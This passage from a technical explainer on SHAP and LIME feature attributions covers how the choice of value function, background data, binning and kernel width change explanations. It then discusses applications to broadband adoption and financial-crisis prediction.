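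These proofs use constructed examples, so they do not show how often the problem is serious. Liu and colleagues trained boosted trees on 96 public benchmark datasets and split the predictions into main effects and interactions, using both an exact marginal calculation and an older path-dependent algorithm that relies on the same branch counts as TreeSHAP. In 33 datasets, the importance of leading components differed by more than 30% between the two. One dataset used American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the exact calculation, the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the prediction for husbands of prime working age but not for wives, while the path-dependent calculation gave zero for both. Someone relying on the path-dependent result to study the gender gap in earnings would have missed this pattern in the model.

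The results are no better when the target is the conditional rule, which path-dependent TreeSHAP was meant to estimate. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) trained a random forest on 10,000 simulated cases with five features, each pair correlated at 0.7. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate accurate conditional values to compare with the estimates. The path-dependent values were off by about 66% per feature on average, compared with 18% for their own estimator, which counts the training cases compatible with all the known features. TreeSHAP did well when the features were uncorrelated, but its disadvantage grew with the correlation. Its remaining advantage is speed. On the census records, it explained 1,000 cases in about three seconds, while the more accurate estimator took just over a minute, but the time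 saved is a weak reason to accept errors of this size in a report that an analyst produces once.

### Credit for a feature that the model does not use

The marginal and conditional rules disagree in a different way, because neither is a poor estimate of the other. Suppose, for example, that in a simpler model the predicted risk depends only on schooling, at 30% if schooling is low and 10% if it is not, and that the population is the same as before. The baseline is 20%, so SHAP has 10 percentage points to divide among the features for the rural jobseeker with low schooling.

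Under the marginal rule, schooling gets all 10 points and address gets none. Under the conditional rule, learning that a jobseeker is rural raises the expected prediction from 20% to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26%, because most rural jobseekers have low schooling. Address therefore adds 6 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 3 points, which leaves 7 for schooling.

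A jobseeker with low schooling who lives in a town has the same prediction of 30%. The conditional rule assigns this person 13 points for schooling and −3 for address. Two people with the same schooling and the same prediction receive different explanations because of a feature the model does not use.

This does not violate the dummy axiom, which gives no credit to a feature that adds nothing. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains that the axiom applies to the value function. Under the conditional rule, address changes the value function from 20 to 26. Readers of the explanation, however, probably take the axiom to mean that a feature the model doesn't use gets no credit, and only the marginal rule guarantees that. In the paper's example, two yes/no features always agree and the model uses one of them, but the conditional rule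 gives the unused feature half the credit.

Some analysts want SHAP to give credit to features that the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using American health survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it among the features to explain, the conditional rule gave it credit because it correlates with the features that the model did use. They suggest that this could help to detect hidden bias, where a model excludes a sensitive feature but relies on others that stand in for it. An employment office, for example, could check whether a model that excludes nationality still produces scores that vary with it. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary correlation analysis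 can also find such stand-ins, and it is simpler to explain.

### The dispute over the right rule

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because that function is hard to estimate, their KernelSHAP algorithm approximates it with the marginal one. Two groups examined this approximation in 2019 and reached opposite conclusions.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accepted the conditional values as the target. They warned that treating dependent features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and developed better estimators. Janzing and colleagues argued that this approximation, which gives the marginal values, was already the right quantity, and they wanted to stop others from "improving" it. For the schooling-only model, which is linear, the correct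 division is 7 and 3 if the conditional values are the target, and 10 and 0 if the marginal values are. Better estimation cannot settle this, since the two groups disagree about which quantity to estimate.

The case that Janzing and colleagues make for the marginal rule rests on a distinction between a person's real characteristics and the numbers that someone enters into the model. Only the entered numbers cause the output. Changing one entry leaves the other entries as they were, so the average over the unknown ones should not depend on the known ones. In the notation of causal inference,

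E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

where Y is the model's output, not the outcome in the world. This is the origin of the label "interventional". The argument requires no knowledge of how schooling affects where people live, and for the same reason the resulting values contain no information about it. *Causal Shapley Values* is the title of a 2020 paper that reserves the word "causal" for a variant intended to include such real-world relations.

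Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal values, which are "true to the model", and conditional values, which are "true to the data", should depend on the purpose. Their example for using marginal values is a bank customer who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application. They trained a model of loan defaults on records from an online lender, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of SHAP value, and set the features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is the change that comes from setting a feature to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition but is not independent evidence that marginal values serve applicants better.

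The conditional rule is useful, for example, in the search for genes that affect how cancer cells respond to a drug. Many genes are correlated, and a model may use one gene and ignore those correlated with it, more or less by chance. In a simulation, the conditional ranking found more of the genes that actually affected the outcome.

For the jobseekers, this suggests that the marginal rule suits an auditor who asks how the scoring model uses an address, while the conditional rule is better suited to a researcher who asks what an address reveals about the risk. Neither rule answers the policy question of whether moving people would change their risk. In the version of the example where poor health explains the whole difference between town and countryside, moving people would not change their risk, yet every column of the table above gives address a positive value.

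### What each rule costs

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice a "catch-22" because both rules have serious drawbacks.

The marginal rule combines one person's known features with other people's values for the rest, which can produce impossible cases. For example, if a model uses the number of jail bookings in the last six months and in the last five years, the marginal rule will create people with three bookings in the last six months and none in the last five years. Real people's SHAP values are calculated partly from the model's predictions for these cases, which depend on how its trees happen to extend beyond the training data.

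In an extreme version of the jobseeker example, half of all jobseekers have both low schooling and a rural address, with a true risk of 50%, and the other half have neither, with a true risk of 10%. A tree that splits only on schooling and a tree that splits only on address both predict these risks exactly. For someone with both features, the marginal rule gives schooling 20 points and address none in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. This is because the rule uses the trees' predictions for jobseekers with only one of the two features, which differ between the trees even though no such jobseekers exist. The conditional rule gives each feature 10 points in both trees.

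Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. An auditor may need to know that a model responds only to address, since next year's applicants could include people who don't fit the pattern. A researcher studying unemployment would be misled, because the model's reliance on address is an accident of training. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can deliberately hide discrimination by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not in the artificial cases, so that the explanations look fair.

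The conditional rule avoids impossible cases but creates a second modelling problem. The analyst needs to know how the unknown features are distributed for every possible set of known ones. Often no other case in the data shares the person's exact values, so the available methods add assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, while Zhou and colleagues fit a small predictive model at each split. Two analysts who both choose the conditional rule can therefore still get different answers for the same prediction.

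The conditional rule also makes SHAP values depend on which features are listed. Suppose the employment office's records include an extra column, "no school certificate", that always agrees with low schooling and so adds no information. In the main example, the conditional values for the rural jobseeker with low schooling were 11.5 for schooling and 9.5 for address. With the extra column, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for a duplicated feature gives address about 7.7 and the two schooling columns about 6.7 each, or 13.3 together. Address loses credit because it now comes first in only a third of the possible orders instead of half, and in the other orders its information is already partly known. An agency could make a sensitive feature look less important by adding near-copies of another feature.

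The way a feature is coded can also change its SHAP value. Software often splits a feature such as region into several yes/no columns, and analysts add up the columns' SHAP values to get a value for region. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum generally differs from the value region would have as a single feature. In their simulated example, changing the coding could even change the sign. They recommend treating the columns as one feature within the Shapley calculation. Analysts can also group other closely related features, such as the jail-booking counts. The calculation then no longer divides credit within the group, where the marginal and conditional rules are most likely to disagree.

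Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each rule is meaningful in its proper context. The two positions overlap, since both rule out reporting a SHAP value without a stated purpose. Even with good reason to choose the marginal rule, an analyst must still ask how many of the artificial cases could exist. An analyst who chooses the conditional rule must defend the model of the features behind it.

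### Software defaults and background data

Analysts often use whichever rule their software applies by default. The Python package shap has a setting for tree models called "feature_perturbation", where "interventional" selects the marginal rule and "tree_path_dependent" selects the branch-count rule. Filom and colleagues reported in 2023 that "interventional" was the default, but it requires background data, so an analyst who supplied none cannot have obtained marginal values. XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular boosted-tree packages, have their own SHAP functions, which Liu and colleagues describe as path-dependent. Two analysts can therefore get different SHAP values for the same XGBoost model if one uses shap with background data and the other uses XGBoost's own function. Defaults also change between versions, so the setting is worth checking each time.

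Under the marginal rule, the background data define the population with which SHAP compares each person. The effect can be larger than that of the value function. These are the marginal values for the same jobseeker, with the same model and three different backgrounds:

| Background data | Baseline | Schooling | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobseekers | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Rural jobseekers only | 44 | 6 | 0 |
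| Town jobseekers only | 14 | 20 | 16 |

A regional office that used its own rural clients as background data would find that address had no influence, because all of those clients have rural addresses. The national ministry would find that address accounted for 8 of 21 points. Both would be right about their own comparison, but a reader who saw only the bar charts could easily think the two offices had used different models.

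The number of background cases also matters, because a small sample may not represent the population well. With 100 jobseekers drawn at random, the value of 13 for schooling would typically be off by about 1.3 points and the value of 8 for address by about 0.8. With 1,000, the errors would be about 0.4 and 0.3. Filom and colleagues cite advice in the shap documentation to use between 100 and 1,000 cases. But according to Liu and colleagues, the package uses no more than 100, so an analyst who supplies thousands may not benefit from them.

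In the 96 benchmark datasets, Liu and colleagues found that samples of 50 background cases changed the importance of leading components by more than 30% in 18 datasets, and samples of 100 did so in nine. They suggest computing the results with 100 cases and again with 200 to see whether the two sets agree. Faster algorithms now make larger samples practical. For a small boosted model with 8,000 cases to explain and 8,000 background cases, the method in shap took almost five minutes after the researchers removed the limit, while their own method took just over one second. Filom and colleagues offer another solution for CatBoost, a package whose trees use the same split across each level. For these trees, the analyst can use the stored leaf counts to calculate marginal values based on the entire training set, without drawing a background sample.

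## How does LIME explain one case, and when does it mislead?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's predictions for artificial cases. The simple model, called a local surrogate, is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a year before SHAP. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave simply for cases close to one person's.

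### The algorithm

For data in a table, LIME works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of artificial cases.
2. Obtain the model's prediction for each one.
3. Give each case a weight that falls with its distance from the person.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to these predictions, so that cases with higher weights count for more.
5. Report the linear model's coefficients.

In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

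Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where f is the model, z an artificial case, z′ a simplified description of that case, and π(z) its weight. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it as a limit on length: a surrogate may have up to K features, and anything longer is ruled out.

The documentation of the LIME package for Python gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
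| Numerical features | Cut into four bins at the quartiles of the training data |
| Artificial cases | 5,000 |
| Kernel width (how slowly the weights fall with distance) | 0.75 × √(number of features) |
| Length of explanation | At most 10 features |
| Surrogate | Ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients slightly |

With binning, the simplified description z′ records only whether each feature falls in the same bin as the person's value, so LIME reports one coefficient for "age between 44 and 56" rather than a coefficient per year of age. To generate samples, the software takes each feature separately, picks a bin at random and then picks a value inside it (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). This can produce impossible combinations of values, as the marginal value function does in SHAP.

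With binning, the distance depends on the number of features, k, on which the artificial case and the person fall in different bins. The weight is exp(−k/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, a case that differs from the person on all d features has a weight of exp(−d/1.125d), or 0.41, whatever the value of d. The explanation is therefore not very local, because such a case still counts 41% as much as an exact match. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), which would raise the figure to 51%.

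The four-cell model, with equal cells, illustrates the calculation. For the rural jobseeker with low schooling, the four kinds of artificial case have weights of 1, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.41. The weighted regression gives 26.1 points for low schooling and 16.1 for a rural address, with an intercept of 6.3. In the model, low schooling adds 30 points in the countryside and 20 in town. LIME's 26.1 is an average of these two effects, weighted towards the countryside because this jobseeker lives there.

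The intercept and coefficients add up to 48.5%, while the model predicts 50%. SHAP values always account for the whole prediction, but LIME coefficients need not, because a linear surrogate has no term for the interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the person. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit and showing it to the user. The package returns R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces, which is 0.98 here.

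### A threshold at age 50

Trees are awkward for LIME because their predictions are flat between cut points and jump at them. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for everyone under 50 and 30% from 50 on, and the person is 49. Suppose also that binning is switched off and the software samples ages around the person's own, both options in the package. The artificial ages then follow a normal distribution centred on 49. The weights have the same bell shape, so with enough artificial cases the result matches an unweighted fit to a narrower normal distribution.

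The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of age and prediction divided by the variance of age. If s is the standard deviation of the weighted ages and φ is the standard normal density, this comes to 20 × φ(1/s)/s points a year:

| Standard deviation of the weighted ages (years) | Share of the weight on ages 50 and over | Slope (points a year) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
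| 1 | 16% | 4.84 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 46% | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The model's own slope at 49 is zero. The narrowest setting gives a slope close to that, but it doesn't show that the risk triples at age 50. The middle setting shows the jump at about a quarter of its actual size. The widest setting implies that someone ten years younger would have a risk 8 points lower, but the model gives both people the same risk. The widest setting also has the highest R², so a high R² does not show that an explanation is local.

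The default width falls near the bottom of the table. With 20 features and a standard deviation of 12 years among real ages, the weighting narrows the spread only to 11.5 years, and the slope is about 0.7. In a large ensemble with hundreds of small steps, an average slope can be a fair summary of the general trend, though the width still determines which steps are averaged.

### What the coefficients converge to

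Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of artificial cases grows, and they derive those values for the default, binned version. When the kernel is wide, the coefficient of feature j approaches

βⱼ = [p/(p − 1)] × ( E[f | feature j in the person's bin] − E[f] ),

where p is the number of bins and the averages run over the artificial cases. This equals the average prediction with feature j in the person's bin minus the average with it in the other bins. If the model has no interactions, the same result holds at any width.

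LIME has some reassuring properties. A feature that the model does not use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The explanation of a forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. For a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient.

The age example also shows two drawbacks of using bins. First, people with different predictions can get the same explanation. Suppose the quartiles fall at 32, 44 and 56, and half of the artificial ages between 44 and 56 are 50 or over. The average predictions in the four bins are then 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%, so the coefficient for "age between 44 and 56" is 20 − (10 + 10 + 30)/3 = +3.3 points. A 49-year-old with a predicted risk of 10% and a 53-year-old with a predicted risk of 30% both get this coefficient. Second, the explanation depends on where the bin boundaries fall. If the quartiles fell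 at 38, 50 and 60, the averages would be 10%, 10%, 30% and 30%, and the 49-year-old's coefficient would be −13.3 points. The explanation would then show being 49 as lowering the predicted risk instead of raising it, even though the model is the same.

The number of bins can also reduce a feature's LIME coefficient to about zero, even when the model uses that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features for a case near the middle of the data. With four bins, the coefficients were clearly different from zero, but with five, nearly all of them were about zero. The case now fell in the central bin, where the average prediction equaled the average across the other bins.

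LIME measures distance by counting bins, which causes a further problem for tree models. An artificial case far from the person on one feature still counts as near if it shares the person's bin on the others. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on two features, and its predictions were the same everywhere except in one area, where they were higher. LIME still gave the first feature a large coefficient for people well away from that area, because their values for that feature fell in the same bin as the area. The researchers expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, since shared bins of this kind are then less common.

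### Unstable explanations and their remedies

Two runs of LIME on the same person draw different artificial cases and so give different coefficients. Suppose the surrogate typically misses the model's predictions by 10 points. A coefficient for a quartile bin then varies between runs by about 0.3 points with the default 5,000 cases, and by about 1 point with 500. Even with 5,000 cases, two features with true coefficients of 4.0 and 4.3 would appear in the wrong order in roughly one run in four. A fixed random seed makes the output repeatable, but it hides this noise without reducing it.

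Narrow kernels make the problem worse because they give few artificial cases much weight. In the age example, suppose again that real ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, and that weighting reduces the standard deviation of the artificial ages to 1 year. Cases within two years of 49 then carry about 95% of the weight, but only about 660 of the 5,000 would be that close.

Instability between similar people has a different cause, and more sampling does not fix it. LIME gives the same explanation to people in the same bins, but it can give quite different explanations to two almost identical people on either side of a bin boundary. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest this may explain the instability Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in 2018. For a tree model, some of these changes are correct because the prediction itself may jump between the two people. The changes are wrong when they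 occur at LIME's boundaries but not at the model's.

Each of the available remedies deals with one fault and has its own cost:

| Fault | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients vary between runs | More artificial cases | Halving the noise takes four times as many predictions |
| Different people in one bin get the same explanation | Ten bins instead of four | Fewer artificial cases share the person's bin, so noise rises by about 40% |
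| Coefficients depend on where the bins fall | No binning | One slope has to describe every jump, as in the age example |
| Distant cases count as near | Measure distance by the actual values | The kernel width can erase a feature |

The first of these is usually practical. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 artificial cases to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

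The last one, kernel width, is riskier. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a version of LIME that measures distance using actual feature values. Their test model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and it ignored eight other features. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the two active features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on them equally strongly. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient fell to zero. LIME's default distance prevents this effect for linear models, but not for all models. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a non-linear model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign. They recommend a wide kernel for this reason, but it loses much of the local focus that LIME was designed to provide.

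Other software changes LIME's design. The R package localModel chooses bins separately for each person, and iml uses none. BayesLIME models the uncertainty in the coefficients, so a reader can see how much is noise, but the analyst still chooses the bins and the width. Ribeiro and colleagues later proposed Anchors, which replaces the coefficients with an if-then rule. A rule such as "if age is under 50, the predicted risk is low" suits a tree's sharp thresholds better than a slope does, but it does not show how much each feature contributes.

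### Why LIME and SHAP need not agree

LIME and SHAP can give different numbers, or even opposite signs, for a simple model. In the linear model, each year out of work adds 4 points to the predicted risk. Suppose a jobseeker has been out of work for six months, when the average is two years. Suppose also that the artificial cases in LIME's four bins average 0.3, 1, 2 and 4.7 years, and that this jobseeker is in the lowest bin.

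| Method | Result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| LIME without bins | +4 | Change in the prediction for one more year out of work |
| LIME with default bins | −9.1 | Average prediction in the person's bin minus the average in the other bins |
| SHAP | −6 | Contribution of this person's six months, compared with the average duration |

All three results correctly describe the same model, but a caseworker who saw +4 in one report and −6 in another could easily conclude that one of them was wrong. The default version of LIME is more like SHAP than the version without bins is, because it also compares the person with other people. Its comparison is coarser, though. It would give a coefficient of zero to everyone in the third bin, where the average is two years, while SHAP would give zero only to people at exactly two years.

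In the four-cell model, LIME's values of 26.1 and 16.1 are nearly twice the SHAP values of 13.75 and 8.75. LIME compares having low schooling with not having it, while SHAP compares it with a population in which half the people already have low schooling. Both methods rank the features in the same order here, but they can differ. If a feature has a large coefficient but the person's value is close to average, an unbinned LIME explanation can rank it first while SHAP ranks it last.

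KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by regression, closely resembles LIME, but its weights depend on how many features are known rather than on how closely a case resembles the person. Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements between SHAP and LIME to implicit choices in each method, namely the value function in SHAP and the distribution of artificial cases in LIME. In their view, asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

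### What analysts do when the methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Twenty-four accepted that the sizes of the numbers were not comparable between methods, but they expected the top features, their order and their signs to match.

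The researchers then measured how much six methods agreed on these points. Their tabular data were American records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, and the 1,000 German credit records that Breiman also used, with 20 features each. The models included a random forest and boosted trees. Only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain the tree models, because the other four methods need gradients (the model's slopes), which trees do not supply.

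Some of the clearest results come from a neural network trained on the defendants' records. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for several defendants, so one method tended to rank highly what the other ranked low. The methods agreed more on which features made the top five, but this is weak evidence of agreement because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger in the German data, possibly because its larger number of features allows more orderings. Levels of disagreement were similar for the random forest and the boosted trees.

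Sampling noise probably did not cause the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and for the defendants' records they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 sets of features, which makes it exact. The amount of disagreement also depended on the type of data. In an image task where LIME and KernelSHAP used the same patches of each image, the correlation between their rankings was 0.90.

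To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers showed 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for the neural network. The pairs agreed to varying degrees. Participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers. When they saw disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was one of the two options. The main reasons they gave were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data (23%).

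Choosing between explanations by intuition works poorly if the purpose is to find mistakes in the model. Suppose an employment model relies on postcode because of an error in the records. An analyst who expects education to matter will prefer whichever explanation puts education first, and may discard the one that would have revealed the error. Choosing by a method's reputation is not much better, because the reputation does not depend on the model or the person whose case is being explained.

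Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as ease of use or a favourite algorithm, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The group was small and not a random sample of analysts, and none of the tasks involved a policy decision. Still, the responses suggest that reporting two methods side by side is a safeguard only if the analyst has decided beforehand what a disagreement would mean.

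One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the model so that its explanations agree, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. This could spare users confusion, but it changes the model without establishing which explanation of the original model was appropriate. Even when two methods agree on a number, that number may not be informative.

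In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general, unless the reader knows that the trees are shallow. They also suggest that a developer could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the person, not only for that person. For the 49-year-old in the age example, an explanation that age makes no difference could hold for everyone younger, but the region would have to end at 50.

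## What have policy analysts used these explanations for?

Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish five uses of explanations in public agencies, drawing on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profit organisations. Their running example is a police early warning system. It predicts which officers are most likely to be involved in an incident such as unjustified use of force over the next year, so that the department can offer them training or counselling.

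| Use | Who uses the explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Developers | They notice that an important feature records how an investigation ended, which nobody would know at the time of the prediction |
| Deciding whether to adopt the model | Senior police officers | They check that the features that raise officers' scores make sense |
| Deciding whether to act on a prediction | Internal affairs staff | They override a high score that rests on implausible reasons |
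| Choosing an intervention | Internal affairs staff | They give calmer duties to an officer whose score reflects repeated high-stress call-outs |
| Recourse | The officer with the high score | The officer disputes an error in the records or learns what would lower the score |

These uses require different kinds of knowledge, and debugging requires only a correct account of the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a model of deaths from pneumonia that predicted a low risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals routinely gave these patients more intensive care, which the model had no information about. The explanation was useful because it accurately described a pattern that doctors could recognise as dangerous to act on.

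To choose an intervention, the department needs to know what causes incidents as well as how the model predicts them. Calmer duties will prevent incidents only if stressful call-outs help cause them. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that typical explanations are not truly causal, but they expect experts to find useful leads in them. They found no study that had convincingly tested explanations for any of the five uses with officials doing their real work.

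All five uses concern decisions about particular people or places. Analysts also use explanations to study social problems in general and to justify policies to the public. The three studies below, on broadband, financial crises and corruption, include examples of both. Two used Shapley values, one used older methods, and none used LIME.

### Broadband: what kind of help does a place need?

A 2021 US infrastructure law provided about $65 billion for broadband, of which $42.45 billion went to BEAD, a programme that divides money among the states according to how many locations lack service. But many households do not subscribe even where service is available, for example because of cost or a lack of digital skills. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, Han (2026) tried to identify where take-up is low and which obstacles officials should investigate in each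 place.

The data cover 83,359 census tracts, which are neighbourhood-sized areas and make up about 98% of the national total. For each tract, the model predicts the gap

g = (m − r)/m,

where r is the share of households in the tract with broadband and m is the national median, 89.4%. A tract where 80% of households subscribe has a gap of about 0.105. The 65 features describe income, education, age, race, housing, employment and population density. Han left out 23 survey questions about internet use, because they would have let the model predict the outcome from near-copies of itself.

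Han tested the model, built with the boosted-tree package LightGBM, by predicting the gap in each of five regions from the other four. The model's R² was 0.533, and the best linear model's was 0.380. This test is stricter than a random split, which lets a model learn from a tract's neighbours. Han expects a random split would have given an R² above 0.7. Among the 41,274 tracts with below-median take-up, where accuracy mattered most, the model accounted for only about 20% of the variation, so an explanation of its predictions leaves out most of what distinguishes one poorly connected tract from another.

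Han ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. The top feature was an engineered one, the logarithm of median income multiplied by the share of adults with a bachelor's degree. Its value of 0.023 means it moved the predicted take-up by about two percentage points on average. Median income ranked second, followed by two measures of low education.

The model had 14 engineered features of this kind. When Han removed them all and retrained the model, R² was 0.534, practically the same as before. Median income now ranked first, with its mean absolute SHAP value up from 0.018 to 0.030, and the share of adults without a high school diploma ranked second. Han concludes that the product had ranked first because the trees used it for the joint effect of income and education, not because it contained unique information. Income and education matter most to the predictions in both versions of the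 model.

A similar caution applies to the sixth-ranked feature, which multiplies the share of elderly residents by the share of renters. Han suggests that it identifies people who may lack both digital skills and stable housing. But the model predicted just as well without this feature and the 13 others.

The next step was to group the tracts by their SHAP values. Two tracts with different populations could then fall into the same group if the same features lowered their predicted take-up. Han used k-means, a method that sorts cases around a chosen number of centres, and settled on three groups. The take-up figures below are conversions of Han's average gaps:

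| | Well-Connected Moderate | Affordability-Limited Severe | Rural-Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracts | 49,417 | 21,116 | 12,826 |
| Average take-up | 92% | 81% | 80% |
| Poverty rate | 8.5% | 25.2% | 13.8% |
| Adults without a high school diploma | 7.4% | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Residents aged 65 or over | 17.4% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Rural | 7.6% | 3.6% | 99.3% |

The groups depend on the number chosen and the clustering method. A standard measure of how well groups are separated favoured two groups (0.40) over three (0.35), but two would only have divided rural tracts from the rest. Han chose three because they were easier to interpret. A different clustering method, also set to three groups, assigned many tracts differently. Its agreement with k-means was 0.29, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When Han repeated k-means on random resamples of the data,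 agreement was 0.991, so repeating one method made the groups look better supported by the data than they were.

Han also had to choose how to compute the SHAP values, and used LightGBM's built-in path-dependent function to place all 83,359 tracts in groups. The function's results can depend on the order of the splits when features are as closely related as income, poverty and education. Han acknowledges that the data do not determine a unique way to divide credit among such features, and describes the groups as exploratory. The groups are also close to those produced by a simple rule that separates rural from non-rural tracts and then divides the non-rural ones by poverty, so an official could probably form similar groups from two columns of census data.

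Han then tested the model as a way to select tracts for further investigation. The measure was the share of the national gap, added up over all tracts with below-median take-up, that fell within the selected tenth of tracts:

| How the tenth is selected | Share of the national gap |
|---|---|
| Largest actual gaps | 49.8% |
| Largest predicted gaps | 38.0% |
| Lowest median income | 35.2% |
| At random | 20.2% |

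The model's advantage over income alone is 2.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 3.7). The last row looks wrong, since a random tenth of all tracts should contain about 10% of the gap, not 20.2%. One would expect 20.2% from drawing the same number of tracts only from those with below-median take-up. This row does not affect the comparison between the model and income.

For the first row, an agency could rank tracts without the model, because the census survey already reports take-up in every tract. Apart from survey error, that ranking would be better than the model's. Han acknowledges this but argues that the main value lies in the explanations, because take-up figures show that a gap exists but not which factors are associated with it. Of the five uses, this one falls under choosing an intervention.

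Han uses the model's results to match policy programmes to groups. For the low-income group, Han writes that subsidies, income-adjusted pricing and digital skills training "may warrant investigation". Han is firmer about the rural group, writing that "BEAD's infrastructure focus is well-suited to these areas". The model has no data on whether broadband is available in a tract, so it cannot distinguish a missing network from high prices or weak competition. Han acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper and calls for pilot programmes to test the matches.

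### Financial crises: giving reasons for an early warning

Financial regulators can require banks to hold more capital when the risk of a crisis is rising. Doing so unnecessarily is costly, but missing a crisis can cost far more. In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) built a model to warn of crises one to two years ahead. The Bank of England, the kind of institution that might use the results, first published the work as a staff working paper in 2020.

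The data cover 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016. The researchers excluded the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, the aftermath of each crisis and years with missing data, which left 1,249 observations, each for one country in one year. Of these, 95 fell in the two years before one of 49 crises. The 12 features include growth in credit, consumption and public debt, and the slope of the yield curve (the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate). Two global features average credit growth and the yield curve slope, respectively, over all the other countries.

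The most accurate model was a variant of the random forest called extremely randomised trees. It trains each tree on all the training data, draws a random cut point for each of several features, and keeps the best of these splits. Its AUC was 0.870, compared with 0.822 for logistic regression, the usual benchmark. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pre-crisis year than to a randomly chosen normal year.

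When both models were set to catch 80% of the pre-crisis years, the tree ensemble gave a false alarm in 18% of normal years and logistic regression in 31%. Because crises are rare, most of the tree ensemble's warnings were still false. It caught about 76 of the 95 pre-crisis years and raised about 208 false alarms, so roughly 27% of its warnings were correct, compared with about 18% for logistic regression. Bluwstein and colleagues point out that some of the false alarms came more than two years before a crisis, or in years when other countries had one.

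These results come from cross-validation on randomly divided data, which lets the model learn from later crises when it predicts earlier ones. In a test that used only past data to predict crises after 1945, the AUC was 0.813 for the tree ensemble and 0.789 for logistic regression. The difference was not statistically significant, so the case for the tree ensemble is weaker when the task is to predict future crises, as it would be for a regulator.

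Bluwstein and colleagues explained the predictions with Shapley values, which they calculated for cases outside the training data using the marginal value function. They preferred Shapley values to LIME and other methods because those methods do not generally satisfy the Shapley axioms. The four most important features were the global yield curve slope, global credit growth, the domestic slope and domestic credit growth. The two global features were the top two in all five types of model they compared, so their importance is unlikely to be an artifact of one algorithm.

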